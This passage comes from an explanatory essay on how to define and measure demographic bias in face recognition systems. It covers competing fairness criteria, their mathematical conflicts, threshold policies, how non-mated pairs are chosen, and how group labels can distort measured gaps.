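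Non-mated pairs are harder to match for difficulty, because their difficulty depends on how much two strangers resemble each other, and it isn't clear who should judge that. The algorithm's own similarity score is unsuitable because pairs with equal scores always get the same decision, so a tester who matched pairs by score would never find a difference. Test designers face a milder version of this circularity. They usually estimate ability from the total score on the same test, so they can miss a fault that affects all the questions equally. A tester of face recognition could use an outside measure of resemblance, such as kinship, ratings by trained examiners or the scores of other algorithms. But examiners may be better at telling apart faces of their own race, and other algorithms may have been trained on the same unbalanced photographs. None of these measures seems good enough to settle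 whether the strangers in one group really look more alike.

Researchers who study predictions about people also disagree about what to hold equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that the principle of treating like cases alike can support both sides. One side compares people with the same actual outcome, and the other compares people with the same score.

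### Six candidate criteria

The table lists six criteria by which a demographic differential could count as bias. T is the threshold, and A and B are any two groups.

| Criterion | What an unbiased system would do |
|---|---|
| Equal error rates | FMR_A(T) = FMR_B(T) and FNMR_A(T) = FNMR_B(T) |
| Equal separation | When each group's threshold gives it the same FMR, the groups also have the same FNMR, whatever that FMR is |
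| Equal reliability | P(mated pair \| score s) is the same in A and B for every s, or P(mated pair \| declared match) is the same |
| No effect of group membership | P(error) stays the same if only the group changes from A to B and other conditions stay fixed |
| No worse than a benchmark | In every group, the error rate is no higher than that of the benchmark, or the gap between groups is no larger |
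| No unjustified disadvantage in use | Errors leave no group worse off than another without a good reason |

Statistical parity, a well-known criterion from research on hiring, is missing here. It requires an equal share of positive decisions in each group, regardless of the truth about each individual. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to employment and admissions, where an institution may want or have to select the same proportion of each group. It makes little sense at a passport gate, which should reject a larger share of a group that has a larger share of impostors.

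### Equal error rates at one threshold

Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave the first criterion its usual name, equalized odds, in 2016, and Chouldechova calls it error rate balance. Hardt and colleagues also defined equal opportunity, which covers only cases where the right answer is yes. In face recognition, those are comparisons between two images of the same person, so equal opportunity requires equal FNMRs and ignores false matches. It would suit the office door where impostors almost never appear.

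The moral case for equal error rates is based on what people deserve. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, argue that innocent people who consistently get higher risk scores than innocent people in another group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". A traveller who is not on a watch list has likewise done nothing to warrant five times the usual risk of a false match. The criterion also has the practical advantage that each error rate is calculated from only mated or only non-mated pairs, so the proportion of the two in the test does not affect it.

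However, a system can satisfy the criterion without helping anyone. Suppose the false match rate (FMR) is 1 in 10,000 in group A and 5 in 10,000 in group B. The operator could program the system to declare a match at random for another 4 in 10,000 of group A's non-mated pairs. This would equalise the rates by making the system worse for group A without improving it for group B. Philosophers call this levelling down. To avoid rewarding it, Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, propose reporting how the system performs for the worst-served group. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, still compare groups. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it for that group without unreasonably compromising its accuracy for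 others. Adding random false matches for group A would not help a developer pass this test.

Equal error rates can also cause unequal harm, because the same mistake may harm one group more than another. The encyclopedia gives the example of bail, where an excessive amount can be a heavier burden for people who are already disadvantaged. Robert Long argues that a decision-maker should then set different thresholds for different groups, deliberately making the error rates unequal for the sake of fairness.

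### Equal separation at any threshold

Some people want to know how well an algorithm tells faces apart, regardless of where the operator set the threshold. This question fits well with Cavazos and colleagues' reason for expecting equal accuracy, which is that faces of all races should be equally recognisable. A tester can answer the question by comparing the groups' ROC curves. If the curves coincide, the algorithm separates mated from non-mated pairs equally well in both groups.

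The first section described an invented system in which group B's scores ran higher but the two groups' curves were identical. It would pass a criterion that compares only the curves, although it made almost five times as many false matches in group B at a threshold of 0.50. A developer might find this result useful, because it suggests that the algorithm needs a correction to its scores rather than better training. The result is irrelevant to people in group B, because they face the same threshold as everyone else.

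Brown and Russell use the lowest area under the curve (AUC) of any group as one of their main measures of fairness. They say this covers the full operating range, but operators use only a small part of that range. The horizontal axis runs from an FMR of 0 to an FMR of 1, so the part below 1 in 1,000 contributes at most 0.001 to the area. If the system matched all of group A's mated pairs and none of group B's at every threshold in that part, and the curves coincided everywhere else, the two AUCs would differ by only 0.001. Brown and Russell also report the share of mated pairs accepted at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, which avoids the problem, but their headline figure for it combines all groups.

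### Equal reliability of a declared match

An officer who sees a match on a screen doesn't know whether the pair is mated, so she needs to know how often such matches are right and whether that depends on the person's group. Calibration requires that a given score correspond to the same probability of a mated pair in every group. Equal precision, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity, requires that declared matches be right equally often in every group. Brown and Russell write both as formulas for face pairs and note that calibration does not guarantee equal precision. Suppose each score equals the probability that the pair is mated in both groups, and the threshold is 0.5. If most of group A's matches score around 0.99 and most of group B's around 0.6, group B's matches will be wrong far more often.

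Invented numbers show how reliability works. Let the FNMR be 1% in both groups, with the FMR at 1 in 10,000 in group A and 5 in 10,000 in group B. Suppose the system makes a million comparisons in each group, and one in every 1,000 is of a mated pair:

| First invented case | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mated pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct matches | 990 | 990 |
| False matches | about 100 | about 500 |
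| Share of declared matches that are right | 91% | 66% |

About one match in eleven is wrong in group A (91% are correct) and one in three in group B (66% are correct). False matches are this common despite the tiny FMRs because non-mated pairs outnumber mated pairs by 999 to 1, so even a small share of them produces many false matches.

The FMR is a false positive rate, which is different from the share of matches that are wrong. For group A, the FMR is 0.01%, but 9% of matches are wrong. Chouldechova correctly defines the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait, divided by all the people who do not have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead divides by all those predicted to have the trait, which gives the share of positive predictions that are wrong. In a discussion of fairness, this mistake turns a criterion of equal error rates into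 a criterion of equal reliability.

According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Brian Hedden holds that calibration within groups is the only statistical criterion necessary for fairness. Without it, the same score is different evidence about people in different groups, which he sees as treating them differently because of their group. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a decision-maker who knows a score means less for one group has a clear incentive to treat people with that score differently by group. An officer who learned that a third of group B's matches were wrong would have good reason to check those matches again, and might start doing so based on a traveller's appearance.

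Lily Hu objects that a score calibrated for men and women, or for Black and white people, can't be calibrated for every group to which those people belong unless it is perfectly accurate. In an extreme case, the group consists only of non-mated pairs that a system has wrongly matched, so a match in this group is never right, whatever the score. One can reply that nobody cares about a group defined in that way, and that calibration matters for groups such as races and sexes. This seems reasonable, but it means that the score alone doesn't have one meaning for everybody, and that someone has to choose the groups.

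According to Brown and Russell, research on fair face recognition has settled on measures based on calibration. This seems inconsistent with NIST's tests and most of the studies in the previous section, which compare error rates. Brown and Russell's experiments do show that calibration can fail. On one benchmark with an older network, a single conversion from scores to probabilities overestimated how often matches were correct for Asian faces and underestimated it for white faces. Their remedy adjusts the conversion according to where a pair of faces lies in the embedding space, without using anyone's race. Its effect on accuracy was mixed. With a more recent network and an FMR of 1 in 1,000, the simplest version raised the share of mated pairs accepted from 61.7% to 63.7% on the same benchmark and lowered it from 87.8% to 87.0% on another.

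### Why equal error rates and equal reliability conflict

In the first case, group B had a higher FMR and less reliable matches, so a tester would find bias by either criterion. Now give group B the same error rates as group A, but let one comparison in 100 be of a mated pair:

| Second invented case | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| FMR | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| FNMR | 1% | 1% |
| Mated pairs in a million comparisons | 1,000 | 10,000 |
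| Correct matches | 990 | 9,900 |
| False matches | about 100 | 99 |
| Share of declared matches that are right | 91% | 99% |

The system has equal error rates and unequal reliability. Chouldechova's equation connects the two. In the terms of face recognition, with p for the share of comparisons that are of mated pairs and R for the share of declared matches that are right, it is

FMR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − R) / R × (1 − FNMR)

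If R and the FNMR are the same in both groups but p is not, the FMRs must differ. Dividing the equation for group B by the equation for group A gives

FMR_B / FMR_A = [p_B / (1 − p_B)] / [p_A / (1 − p_A)]

In the second case, this ratio is about 10. To make matches equally reliable without changing the FNMRs, the system would have to make ten times as many false matches per comparison in group B as in group A. A much more accurate algorithm would lower both FMRs and might make the difference too small to matter, but as long as it made any false matches, equal reliability would still require a ratio of about 10.

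Chouldechova worked this out for a dispute about COMPAS, a product that estimates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both sets of figures were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. By the formula above, if the label were equally reliable for both groups and their false negative rates were equal, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was larger, partly because the false negative rates differed too.

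Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general result for scores that serve as probabilities. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for positive cases in both groups, and the same average score for negative cases in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same share of positive cases. For face pairs, the reasoning is short. Suppose a group contains N pairs, of which a share p is mated. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of mated pairs, pN. Let x be the average score of non-mated pairs and y that of mated pairs. Then

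(1 − p)N × x + pN × y = pN

which rearranges to

x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

The other two conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so the left side is also the same. If p differs between the groups, the right side differs. The equation can then hold for both groups only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means the system is always certain and always correct.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ben Green and Lily Hu object that an incompatibility between statistics is not an impossibility of fairness. Their objection is reasonable, since one of the statistics might have little to do with fairness in a given use. The theorems still show that a fallible system cannot satisfy every criterion at once when the shares of positive cases differ between groups.

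The conflict also works somewhat differently in face recognition than in criminal justice. The share of people who reoffend is a fact about a population, even if arrest records measure it badly, whereas the share of comparisons that involve mated pairs depends on how people use the system. It is close to 100% at a passport gate, where nearly all travellers carry their own documents, and close to zero in a search for one suspect among a million strangers. A laboratory can choose any share for its test. The test can indicate error rates at other installations that use the same threshold and similar photographs, but its reliability figures hold only where the share of mated pairs is the same. The conflict disappears if that share is also the same in every group, because equal error rates then produce equal reliability.

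When the shares do differ, it helps to consider what each person needs to know. A traveller who wants to know how likely the system is to wrongly match her face with somebody else's needs the FMR, while an officer deciding how far to trust a match needs its reliability. The error rates should take priority in judging whether the system burdens innocent people in one group more than another, and reliability in deciding what an officer may do based on a match.

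### No effect of group membership

The three criteria so far compare groups under whatever lighting, cameras and delays each group had in the test. A causal criterion instead counts a system as unbiased if changing a person's group, with other conditions held fixed, would not change the chance of an error. This is close to what many people mean when they say that the algorithm itself is biased, and developers need this criterion to know whether to retrain the network or improve the lighting. Researchers test it with photographs or artificial faces that differ in controlled ways.

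Fabian Beigang proposes a simpler version, which applies equalized odds and predictive parity only to matched people, who are alike in every respect except their group. Test designers do something similar when they compare equally able students, and both methods require deciding what to match.

Suppose women wear more make-up than men, and a researcher finds that the gap between the sexes vanishes when she compares only people without any. She may have shown that sex has no effect on the algorithm, or she may have removed part of what being a woman in front of a camera usually involves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann make this objection more generally. They argue that social practices partly constitute race and sex, so nobody can vary the group and hold everything connected with it fixed. Naftali Weinberger replies that an experimenter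 can still vary the signals from which others read a person's race or sex. This reply works well for names on job applications but less well for faces, because the features that signal race also help to identify the person, and changing them enough makes the face look like someone else's.

A system can also pass the causal test and still fail people in practice. If a camera exposes dark skin badly, a researcher who holds exposure fixed will miss how skin colour leads to errors. Johnson describes a similar case in which an admissions officer relies only on test scores and never learns applicants' sex. Johnson argues that if women score lower because they had less help to prepare, one can still make a case that the procedure is biased against them.

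### No worse than a benchmark

If a border agency rejects a face recognition system because of its performance gaps, an officer will compare the faces instead, and officers have gaps too. This makes it attractive to judge a system against the alternative. Dooley, Downing and colleagues (2021) made such a comparison in *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*. They took photographs of celebrities from two public collections, checked the labels by hand and removed questions that people could answer from clothes or background. This left 905 verification questions, each with two photographs, and 901 identification questions, in which one of nine faces showed the same person as a source photograph. All the faces in a question had the same sex and skin type.

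The researchers put samples of these questions to 545 US residents with no special training, and all of them to six networks that they had trained themselves. The error rates below follow from the accuracies they report:

| Task | Who answered | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | People | 26.6% | 16.9% | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| Verification | Networks | 8.0% | 5.1% | 2.9 | 1.6 |
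| Identification | People | 44.5% | 21.7% | 22.8 | 2.1 |
| Identification | Networks | 10.1% | 5.3% | 4.8 | 1.9 |

The networks made far fewer errors than people in both groups, and their gaps between groups were much smaller in percentage points, but the ratios between the groups' error rates were about the same. The networks would easily meet a criterion that requires lower error rates than people's in every group, but not one that requires a clearly smaller ratio.

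Dooley and colleagues concluded that the disparities of people and networks were statistically similar because the confidence intervals overlapped. For verification, the odds of a correct answer were 1.33 to 1.46 times as high for male faces as for female faces among people, and 1.02 to 1.61 times as high among the networks. The networks' interval is compatible with both almost no gap and a larger gap than people's, so the overlap is weak evidence that the disparities are similar. Two of the three commercial products in the study, from Amazon and Face++, made too few errors for any comparison.

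The study also combines false matches and missed matches into one accuracy figure, so it can't show whether the networks beat people on each. Participants did 4.7% better at identification when the face shared their own sex and skin type, so a different mix of participants would have set a different human benchmark. The researchers warn against extending the results to forensic examiners or police officers. Even with the right people as the benchmark, matching their performance shows only that the system is no worse than they are, and if officers treat a group unfairly, a system with the same gap does too.

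### No unjustified disadvantage in use

The last criterion is the closest to Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, because it concerns what errors do to people. Chouldechova shows how to connect the two in a simple case. If a high-risk label lengthens a sentence from t_min to t_max, the average difference between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend is

(t_max − t_min) × (FPR_Black − FPR_white)

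where FPR is the false positive rate. The same arithmetic applies to the first invented case, in which the FMRs differed by 4 in 10,000. If each false match costs an innocent traveller 30 minutes, people in group B lose an average of 0.7 seconds more per comparison. If it costs 30 hours in a cell, they lose 43 seconds. Neither average sounds serious, which is a weakness of averages, since the whole 30 hours fall on a few people.

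The direction of the harm can also change. The encyclopedia's example is a risk score that wrongly labels more Black prisoners as high-risk. This seems unfair to them if the label keeps them in prison, but not if it gets them helpful services. A gap in false matches could similarly burden people at a watch-list camera and weaken security on a phone. Danks and London note that much of what people call algorithmic bias comes from using an algorithm outside the setting its developers intended, so the same software may be biased in some settings but not others.

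This criterion is the closest to what most people care about, but it is the hardest to apply. Applying it requires facts about the consequences of errors, checks by staff and available alternatives, and then a judgement about which disadvantages are justified. The law has its own rules for that judgement, and reasonable people disagree about it. A testing laboratory can publish error rates for each group, but it has few of the other facts. The organisation that installs the system has to find out how a false match or a missed match affects the people in front of its cameras.

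## Setting the threshold, the face pairs and the groups

After choosing a criterion of bias, a tester still has to set a threshold, decide which pairs of faces to compare and sort people into groups. The tester makes these choices before seeing any results, and each can create, hide or reverse a gap between groups.

### Two equally separable groups at one threshold

Suppose a system's scores follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1. Non-mated pairs average 0 in group A and 0.3 in group B. Mated pairs average 6 in group A and 6.3 in group B. Researchers often use d-prime to summarise how far apart the two curves lie:

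d′ = (mean mated score − mean non-mated score) / √((variance of mated scores + variance of non-mated scores) / 2)

Here d′ is 6 in both groups, so the system separates mated from non-mated pairs equally well. At a threshold of 3.719, the error rates still differ:

| Threshold 3.719 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| FMR | 1.0 in 10,000 | 3.1 in 10,000 |
| FNMR | 1.1% | 0.5% |

The threshold lies 3.719 standard deviations above the average non-mated score in group A, but only 3.419 above it in group B. That small difference triples the false match rate (FMR), because a normal curve falls steeply that far from its centre. The same shift lowers group B's false non-match rate (FNMR), so group B has the higher FMR and group A the higher FNMR. The system fails the criterion of equal error rates but meets that of equal separation.

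Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in the mugshot study mentioned earlier, *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race*. They ran two commercial products and two neural networks, VGG and ResNet, on the MORPH research collection. With all four, both mated and non-mated pairs scored higher among African Americans, which explains why African Americans had more false matches and generally fewer missed matches at a fixed threshold. Grother and colleagues describe the gap in false matches as roughly tenfold.

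For ResNet, d′ was 6.69 for African Americans and 6.59 for white people, so the network separated the two kinds of pairs about equally well in both groups. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the d′ formula works properly only for normal curves, and ResNet's were only roughly normal. The formula also describes the middle of each curve, while false matches come from the extreme tail.

The researchers then compared the groups at equal false match rates, as an ROC curve does, and the algorithms' results no longer agreed. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000 in each group, the older commercial product and VGG missed fewer matches among white people, while the newer product and ResNet missed fewer among African Americans. Holding the FMR equal requires a higher threshold for African Americans, which reduces or eliminates their advantage in missed matches. In the invented system above, the two effects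 cancel exactly. If group B's mated scores were only 0.2 higher than group A's, group A would miss fewer matches, and if they were 0.4 higher, group B would. The direction of the gap can therefore depend on whether the researcher fixes the threshold or the FMR.

A shared threshold can also produce a large gap in missed matches. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2020), in *Fairness in Biometrics*, selected mated pairs from two women and two men whose scores were close to the average for their sex. The women's pairs scored about −0.64 and −0.63, and the men's about −0.16 and −0.17. The network's threshold was −0.53, so the system rejected both women's pairs and accepted both men's.

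### How separate thresholds hide a gap

Many papers report one accuracy figure for each group, the share of all pairs, mated and non-mated, that the system judges correctly. Researchers often calculate it at the threshold that gives each group its best result. In the invented system, with equal numbers of mated and non-mated pairs, the best thresholds are 3.0 for group A and 3.3 for group B, and accuracy is 99.87% for both. The threefold gap in false matches disappears, as it would in the trade association's comparison at equal false match rates, because the two thresholds differ by exactly as much as the groups' scores do.

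Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues wrote in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (August 2026) that most papers still report accuracy with a separate threshold for each group. They don't give a count, so this is an informed impression from specialists. They also note that the 2024 ISO testing standard recommends one threshold for all groups.

Their own results include an improvement that the older measure missed. They tested several methods on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), a benchmark with four ethnic groups, and reported both kinds of measure. One method adjusts the scores to bring the groups' distributions closer together. With the smaller of two networks, the adjustment left the average accuracy at 95.43% and its standard deviation across groups at 0.93 points. Yet at a shared threshold, an index of inequality in missed matches fell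 from 0.135 to 0.108. The accuracy figures did not change because separate thresholds had already compensated for the differences that the method was meant to remove.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Linghu and colleagues replaced the smaller network with the larger one, the spread in accuracy narrowed from 0.93 to 0.67 points. But at a shared threshold, the index for missed matches rose from 0.135 to 0.157, and the index for false matches rose from 0.64 to 0.88. The rise for false matches is weak evidence, because the index values are consistent with a total of only 11 false matches across all four groups. The index for missed matches is based on far more errors.

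Reporting results at a single shared threshold has its own weakness, because the size of a gap changes with the threshold. The 2026 paper *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* therefore recalculates every fairness measure over a range of thresholds.

### Should operators use a different threshold for each group?

If separate thresholds remove the gap on paper, an operator could use them in practice and remove it for real. The table compares three policies for the invented system:

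| Policy | FMR, group A | FMR, group B | FNMR, group A | FNMR, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.719 for everybody | 1.0 in 10,000 | 3.1 in 10,000 | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 4.019 for everybody | 0.3 in 10,000 | 1.0 in 10,000 | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| 3.719 for A, 4.019 for B | 1.0 in 10,000 | 1.0 in 10,000 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Only a separate threshold for each group equalises both types of error. Raising the threshold for everybody protects group B from false matches just as well, but it more than doubles the missed matches in group A. Cavazos and colleagues argue that a uniform threshold "is not adequate or equitable" when the groups' score distributions differ. *Automatic Face Understanding* (2021), which covers the Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) benchmark, proposes a threshold for each subgroup and reports that this balances performance.

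De Freitas Pereira and Marcel object that such a policy might be unethical, since it deliberately treats people differently because of their group. Under the third policy, a member of group B needs a higher score than a member of group A to get through the same gate. People who believe fairness requires the same rule for everybody will object to this even if the error rates come out equal, while those who care about the risk each traveller faces will see the shared threshold as the unequal treatment. Error rates can't settle this disagreement because it is about which criterion of fairness to use.

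A practical objection to group-specific thresholds is that the system has to know each person's group, which may require another classifier with its own errors and disparities. In the invented system, those errors have a fairly small effect on the average. Suppose the classifier assigns 12% of each group to the wrong one, and the system uses the threshold for the assigned group. Group B's FMR is then about 1.3 in 10,000, compared with a target of 1.0 and an original rate of 3.1. But the misclassified members of group B still have an FMR of 3.1 in 10,000. A passport gate could avoid the classifier for sex, age and nationality, which the document gives, but not for race.

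The benefit in published tests is uneven. Brown and Russell compared group-specific thresholds with methods that need no group labels, and measured the share of mated pairs accepted at an overall FMR of 1 in 1,000:

| Benchmark and network | No adjustment | Group-specific thresholds | Best method without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFW, ArcFace | 61.7% | 63.9% | 65.9% |
| RFW, AdaFace | 70.8% | 74.1% | 72.4% |
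| BFW, ArcFace | 87.8% | 87.9% | 87.9% |

With ArcFace on RFW, the best method without labels was FairCal, which clusters faces by their embeddings and adjusts the scores in each cluster. It did better than thresholds based on people's actual groups, although group labels helped more with AdaFace. Brown and Russell found that the groups' scores overlap widely and concluded that one adjustment per group is too crude. A threshold that is right for a group on average can still be wrong for many of its members.

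Grother and colleagues considered thresholds tailored to individual users but rejected the idea. The vast majority of systems use one fixed threshold, so tests of those systems have to use one too.

### Which faces to compare

Testers have more choice over non-mated pairs than mated pairs, because they can compare a person with any stranger in the collection. Algorithms rarely confuse a young man with an old woman, so the measured FMR depends heavily on how many such pairs the test includes.

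Suppose pairs within a group have an FMR of 1 in 10,000 in both group A and group B, and pairs from different groups never match. Group A supplies 80% of the images. The tester compares each image with randomly chosen images of other people, and calculates

measured FMR of a group = share of partners from the same group × FMR within the group

For group A, this gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 in 10,000, and for group B, 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 in 10,000. The measured rates differ fourfold, though the algorithm is as likely to confuse two members of group A as two members of group B. The same procedure can reverse a gap. If the FMR within group B were 3 in 10,000, its measured FMR would be 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 in 10,000. Group B would then look safer than group A, even though the FMR within group B is three times as high.

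Yoking restricts non-mated pairs to people of the same demographic group. Cavazos and colleagues recommend it because pairs from different groups lower the average non-mated score and make an algorithm look more accurate than it is. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel also count false matches only within groups. They consider it counterproductive to demand equal false match rates within and across groups, since pairs from different groups naturally produce fewer false matches.

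Grother and colleagues cite a study of a leading commercial algorithm in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race (yoking) gave false match rates about a hundred times as high as pairing people at random. If the same ratio held elsewhere, an operator who set a threshold for one false match in a million random pairs would get about one in 10,000 pairs of people of the same age, sex and race.

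Yoking on race alone may not be enough. Suppose group A is half women and half men, group B is all men, and the algorithm never confuses a woman with a man. Half of group A's non-mated pairs then consist of a woman and a man, which halves the group's measured FMR. Cavazos and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Howard and colleagues that found more false matches among white men than among Black men, contrary to most other work. Howard and colleagues suggested that the wide range of ages in their data might explain the result. That seems plausible, since a group with more varied ages has more pairs that are easy to tell apart.

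A tester can add attributes one at a time to see how much each contributes. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), an annex to the report by Grother and colleagues, did this with 883,356 photographs from immigration offices. For each algorithm, NIST compared about 195 billion pairs at one threshold and calculated the FMR for eight kinds of pairing, from any two strangers to two people of the same sex, age group and country of birth.

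Some benchmarks select strangers who look alike. RFW uses the most difficult non-mated pairs within each ethnic group, while BFW by default draws its pairs at random. An FMR from RFW therefore measures how often lookalikes are falsely matched, not the chance that two random members of a group match.

The right face pairs depend on the purpose of the test. Someone travelling on a stolen passport would presumably choose one with a photograph of a similar person, so yoked pairs model an attack better. In a one-to-many search, the composition of the watch list affects each group's risk, as it did with NIST's gallery. A tester should use yoked pairs to describe the algorithm, but copy the mixture of people at a particular installation to predict errors there.

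### East Asian and white faces in four algorithms

Cavazos and colleagues tested the effects of the threshold, the pairing and the difficulty of the photographs in one experiment. They used images that the University of Notre Dame had collected within one academic year, keeping only indoor photographs of East Asian and white people. The subjects had reported their own race, the conditions were the same for everybody and the age range was narrow. The images came in three sets, called the Good, the Bad and the Ugly in order of increasing difficulty, each with 380 to 389 people.

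The four algorithms covered several generations. A2011 combined three of the best performers from a 2006 NIST test and did not use a deep network. A2015 was an early deep network, and A2017b and A2019 were newer ones. With non-mated pairs yoked by race and sex, the areas under the ROC curve (AUCs) were:

| Algorithm | White faces | East Asian faces |
|---|---|---|
| A2011 | 0.9816 | 0.9770 |
| A2015 | 0.9903 | 0.9738 |
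| A2017b | 0.9997 | 0.9992 |
| A2019 | 0.9997 | 0.9999 |

The newer networks have almost perfect AUCs for both groups, and A2019's is very slightly higher for East Asian faces. But at strict settings, all four algorithms accepted a larger share of mated pairs for white faces. For the two newer networks, this gap appeared only at false match rates below 1 in 1,000, which barely affect the AUC. The ranking of the groups for A2019 therefore depends on the measure used.

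For every algorithm, East Asian faces also needed a higher threshold than white faces to reach the same FMR, so a fixed threshold would produce more false matches among East Asians. Grother and colleagues describe this difference as about tenfold. Unlike the African Americans in MORPH, the East Asians in this experiment were also worse off at equal, strict FMRs.

The gaps were larger on harder images. On the Good images, all the algorithms were nearly perfect for both groups, though A2015 and, to a lesser extent, A2011 did better on white faces at an FMR of 1 in 10,000. On the Bad images, the two older algorithms were more accurate for white faces, and the two newer ones showed almost no gap. On the Ugly images, every algorithm except A2011 was more accurate for white faces, so a test using only the easier images would have missed the gap in the two newer algorithms.

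The exception may be partly an artefact of how the pairs were chosen. The collection's creators sorted the pairs by difficulty using the scores of the top three algorithms in the 2006 test, and A2011 appears to combine those same three. Selecting pairs by an algorithm's own scores tends to even out its results, so the Ugly set may be a poor test of whether A2011 performs differently on the groups.

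Stricter yoking lowered the measured accuracy of all four algorithms, most visibly for A2011 and A2015. The newer networks were evidently better at telling apart people of the same race and sex. The experiment covers only two racial groups at one university, and differences at very low false match rates can depend on a small number of pairs. It is still one of the clearest demonstrations that the same scores can support opposite conclusions.

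### Ways of sorting people into groups

Yoking and all comparisons between groups require group labels. These labels may come from the people in the images, official records, skin measurements, human annotators or software, and each source records something different.

Cavazos and colleagues used self-report, in which people name the group they consider themselves part of. This suits claims about how a social group fares, but people who share a label can look very different, and a short list of categories fits people of mixed race badly. Labels in police records may instead reflect an officer's judgement. Krishnapriya and colleagues checked the MORPH records by hand and found few mistakes, including an African American recorded as white and a white person recorded as African American.

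Grother and colleagues used country of birth, which is easy to obtain from travel documents, as a proxy for race. They point out that it also matters in its own right for travel. A border agency, for example, may want to know whether its gates work for Nigerian visitors whatever their race.

The common skin tone scales are hard to apply to photographs, although skin tone looks more objective. *Racial Bias within Face Recognition* (Yucer, Tektas and colleagues, 2024) explains that the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the best-known scale in 1975 to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet treatment. It began with four types, from skin that always burns to skin that rarely does, and he later added two darker types. An annotator who assigns a Fitzpatrick type from a photograph has to use the skin's colour in the image to guess how it reacts to sunlight.

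The individual typology angle avoids that guess by using measured colour:

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

L is the lightness of the skin and b is its position on a scale from blue to yellow. Doctors measure both with an instrument held to the skin. When researchers calculate them from a photograph, the lighting affects the values. If L is 70 and b is 15, the angle is 53 degrees. If a dimmer photograph of the same face gives an L of 60, the angle drops to 34 degrees, which is typically enough to change the person's category. Grother and colleagues decided against estimating skin tone, partly because the software that does so may itself work differently for different groups.

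Human annotators can label any photograph, but the categories they use vary. According to Yucer and colleagues, RFW sorts people into African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian, while the FairFace collection has seven groups, including Latino and Middle Eastern. DiveFace puts people from India and Bangladesh in the same group as people from sub-Saharan Africa. Yucer and colleagues call the choice of categories subjective, arbitrary and largely undocumented. Labels can also be wrong within a single scheme. Linghu and colleagues found that RFW listed a few people under more than one ethnicity, and had to correct those labels.

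Broad categories partly undo the yoking, so a broad category can seem safer than a narrow one simply because its members look less alike. Suppose the FMR is 9 in 10,000 among African pairs and 3 in 10,000 among Indian pairs, and a tester merges equal numbers of both into one group. Half of the merged group's pairs then consist of one African and one Indian person. If those pairs never match, the merged group has an FMR of (9 + 3)/4 = 3 in 10,000. This equals the rate for Indian pairs alone and no longer shows the high rate among African pairs.

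### When the labels are wrong

Large collections often have no labels, so researchers use software to guess them. Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis*, worked out how its mistakes distort a measured gap. For a group g,

measured error rate of g = Σ (π_a × c_ag × p_a) / Σ (π_a × c_ag)

Both sums run over all the true groups a. Here π_a is the share of people who truly belong to group a, c_ag is the probability that the software labels one of them g, and p_a is their true error rate. The measured rate is therefore an average over everyone the software labels g, correctly or not.

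As an example, let group B make up 10% of the people in a test, with true FNMRs of 1% in group A and 5% in group B:

| Share of each group labelled correctly | Measured FNMR, group A | Measured FNMR, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00% | 5.00% | 5.0 |
| 95% | 1.02% | 3.71% | 3.6 |
| 88% | 1.06% | 2.80% | 2.6 |

Labelling errors affect the smaller group most. If group A has 900 people, group B has 100, and the software is 88% accurate, it correctly labels 88 members of B but also labels 108 members of A as B, so most of the people labelled B belong to A. This error rate is realistic. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues found that FairFace's widely used labelling software agreed with RFW's four ethnic labels 88% of the time, and a rival, DeepFace, 82% of the time. Their own best version reached 95%. These figures measure agreement with RFW's labels, which also contain mistakes.

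A false match involves two people, so both people's group labels have to be right. For example, two groups of equal size might have true FMRs of 1 and 5 in 10,000, with no false matches between the groups. If 88% of labels are correct, about 21% of the pairs labeled as yoked are actually mixed, and the measured FMRs are 0.85 and 3.9 in 10,000. The ratio falls only from 5 to 4.6, but both measured rates are too low.

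In these examples, wrong labels shrink the gap. Random labels would give every group the same measured error rate and hide any gap. With three groups, wrong labels can also create a gap between two groups with the same true error rate. If groups A and B both have an FNMR of 1%, but a tenth of the people labelled B belong to a third group with an FNMR of 5%, group B's measured rate rises to 1.4%.

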